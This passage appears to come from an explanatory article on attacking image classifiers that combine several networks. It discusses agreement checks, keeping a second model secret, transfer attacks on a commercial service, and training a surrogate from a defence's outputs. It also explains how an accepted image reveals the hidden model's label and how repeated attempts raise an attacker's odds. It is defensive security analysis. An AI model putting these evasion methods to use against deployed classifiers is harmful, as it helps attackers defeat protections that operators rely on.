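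Training networks to differ from one another can make an agreement check reject more clean images. With adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training, three CIFAR-10 networks had individual error rates of 9.3 to 9.9 percent, compared with 8.3 to 8.7 percent without it. The ensemble's error rate fell slightly, from 6.78 to 6.56 percent, because averaging the networks' predictions cancelled some of their mistakes. An agreement check does not benefit from this averaging, since it rejects an image whenever one network disagrees with the others.

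In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) train a second model to match the correct labels on the training data but contradict the first model on unfamiliar images from elsewhere. Disagreement is then a sign that neither model has learned enough about such images. With this training, a defence that rejects images when the two models disagree would reject more of them whenever a camera moved to a new setting, even with no attacker involved.

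### A secret second model

A defender might publish one model and hide the other. Hiding the network hardly mattered in "pwnies_please", because that network only had to keep recognising the horse. Secrecy helps more when the defence checks whether the models agree, because the attacker then has to make the hidden model choose a particular wrong label. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the network left out of the attack chose the attacker's intended label on 11 to 46 percent of images, well below the rates for most of the networks the attacker could use.

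The researchers also tested Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. Of the targeted images made on four networks, 76 percent received labels unrelated to the true content, and 18 percent received labels close to the chosen one. For images made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57 and 2 percent. Using several networks therefore helped most, proportionally, with steering the hidden model towards the chosen label. However, the researchers judged the labels by eye, and the service is a decade old.

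An attacker who can query the defence can build a better surrogate. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, describe an attacker who has some of the training images, relabels them with the defence's outputs and trains a network on them. They tested nine defences against this and other kinds of attacker, and seven improved security by less than 25 percent compared with an undefended network. Three of the nine used several models, including ADP and the code-based defence, so at least one of those three was among the seven.

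If such an attacker has the published model, an agreement check reveals the hidden model's label for every image it accepts, because the two labels must match. Each rejection rules out one label. For two networks like the ResNet-152 pair, most ordinary photographs would pass, and the attacker could use each one as a labelled example to train a surrogate of the hidden model.

Hiding the second model reduces the attacker's success on any one image. *On Adaptive Attacks* notes that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. But an attacker who needs only one image to get through can keep trying. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of passing and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five different photographs has an 83 percent chance of getting at least one through. Limiting repeated attempts may therefore protect the system more than hiding the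 second model does.
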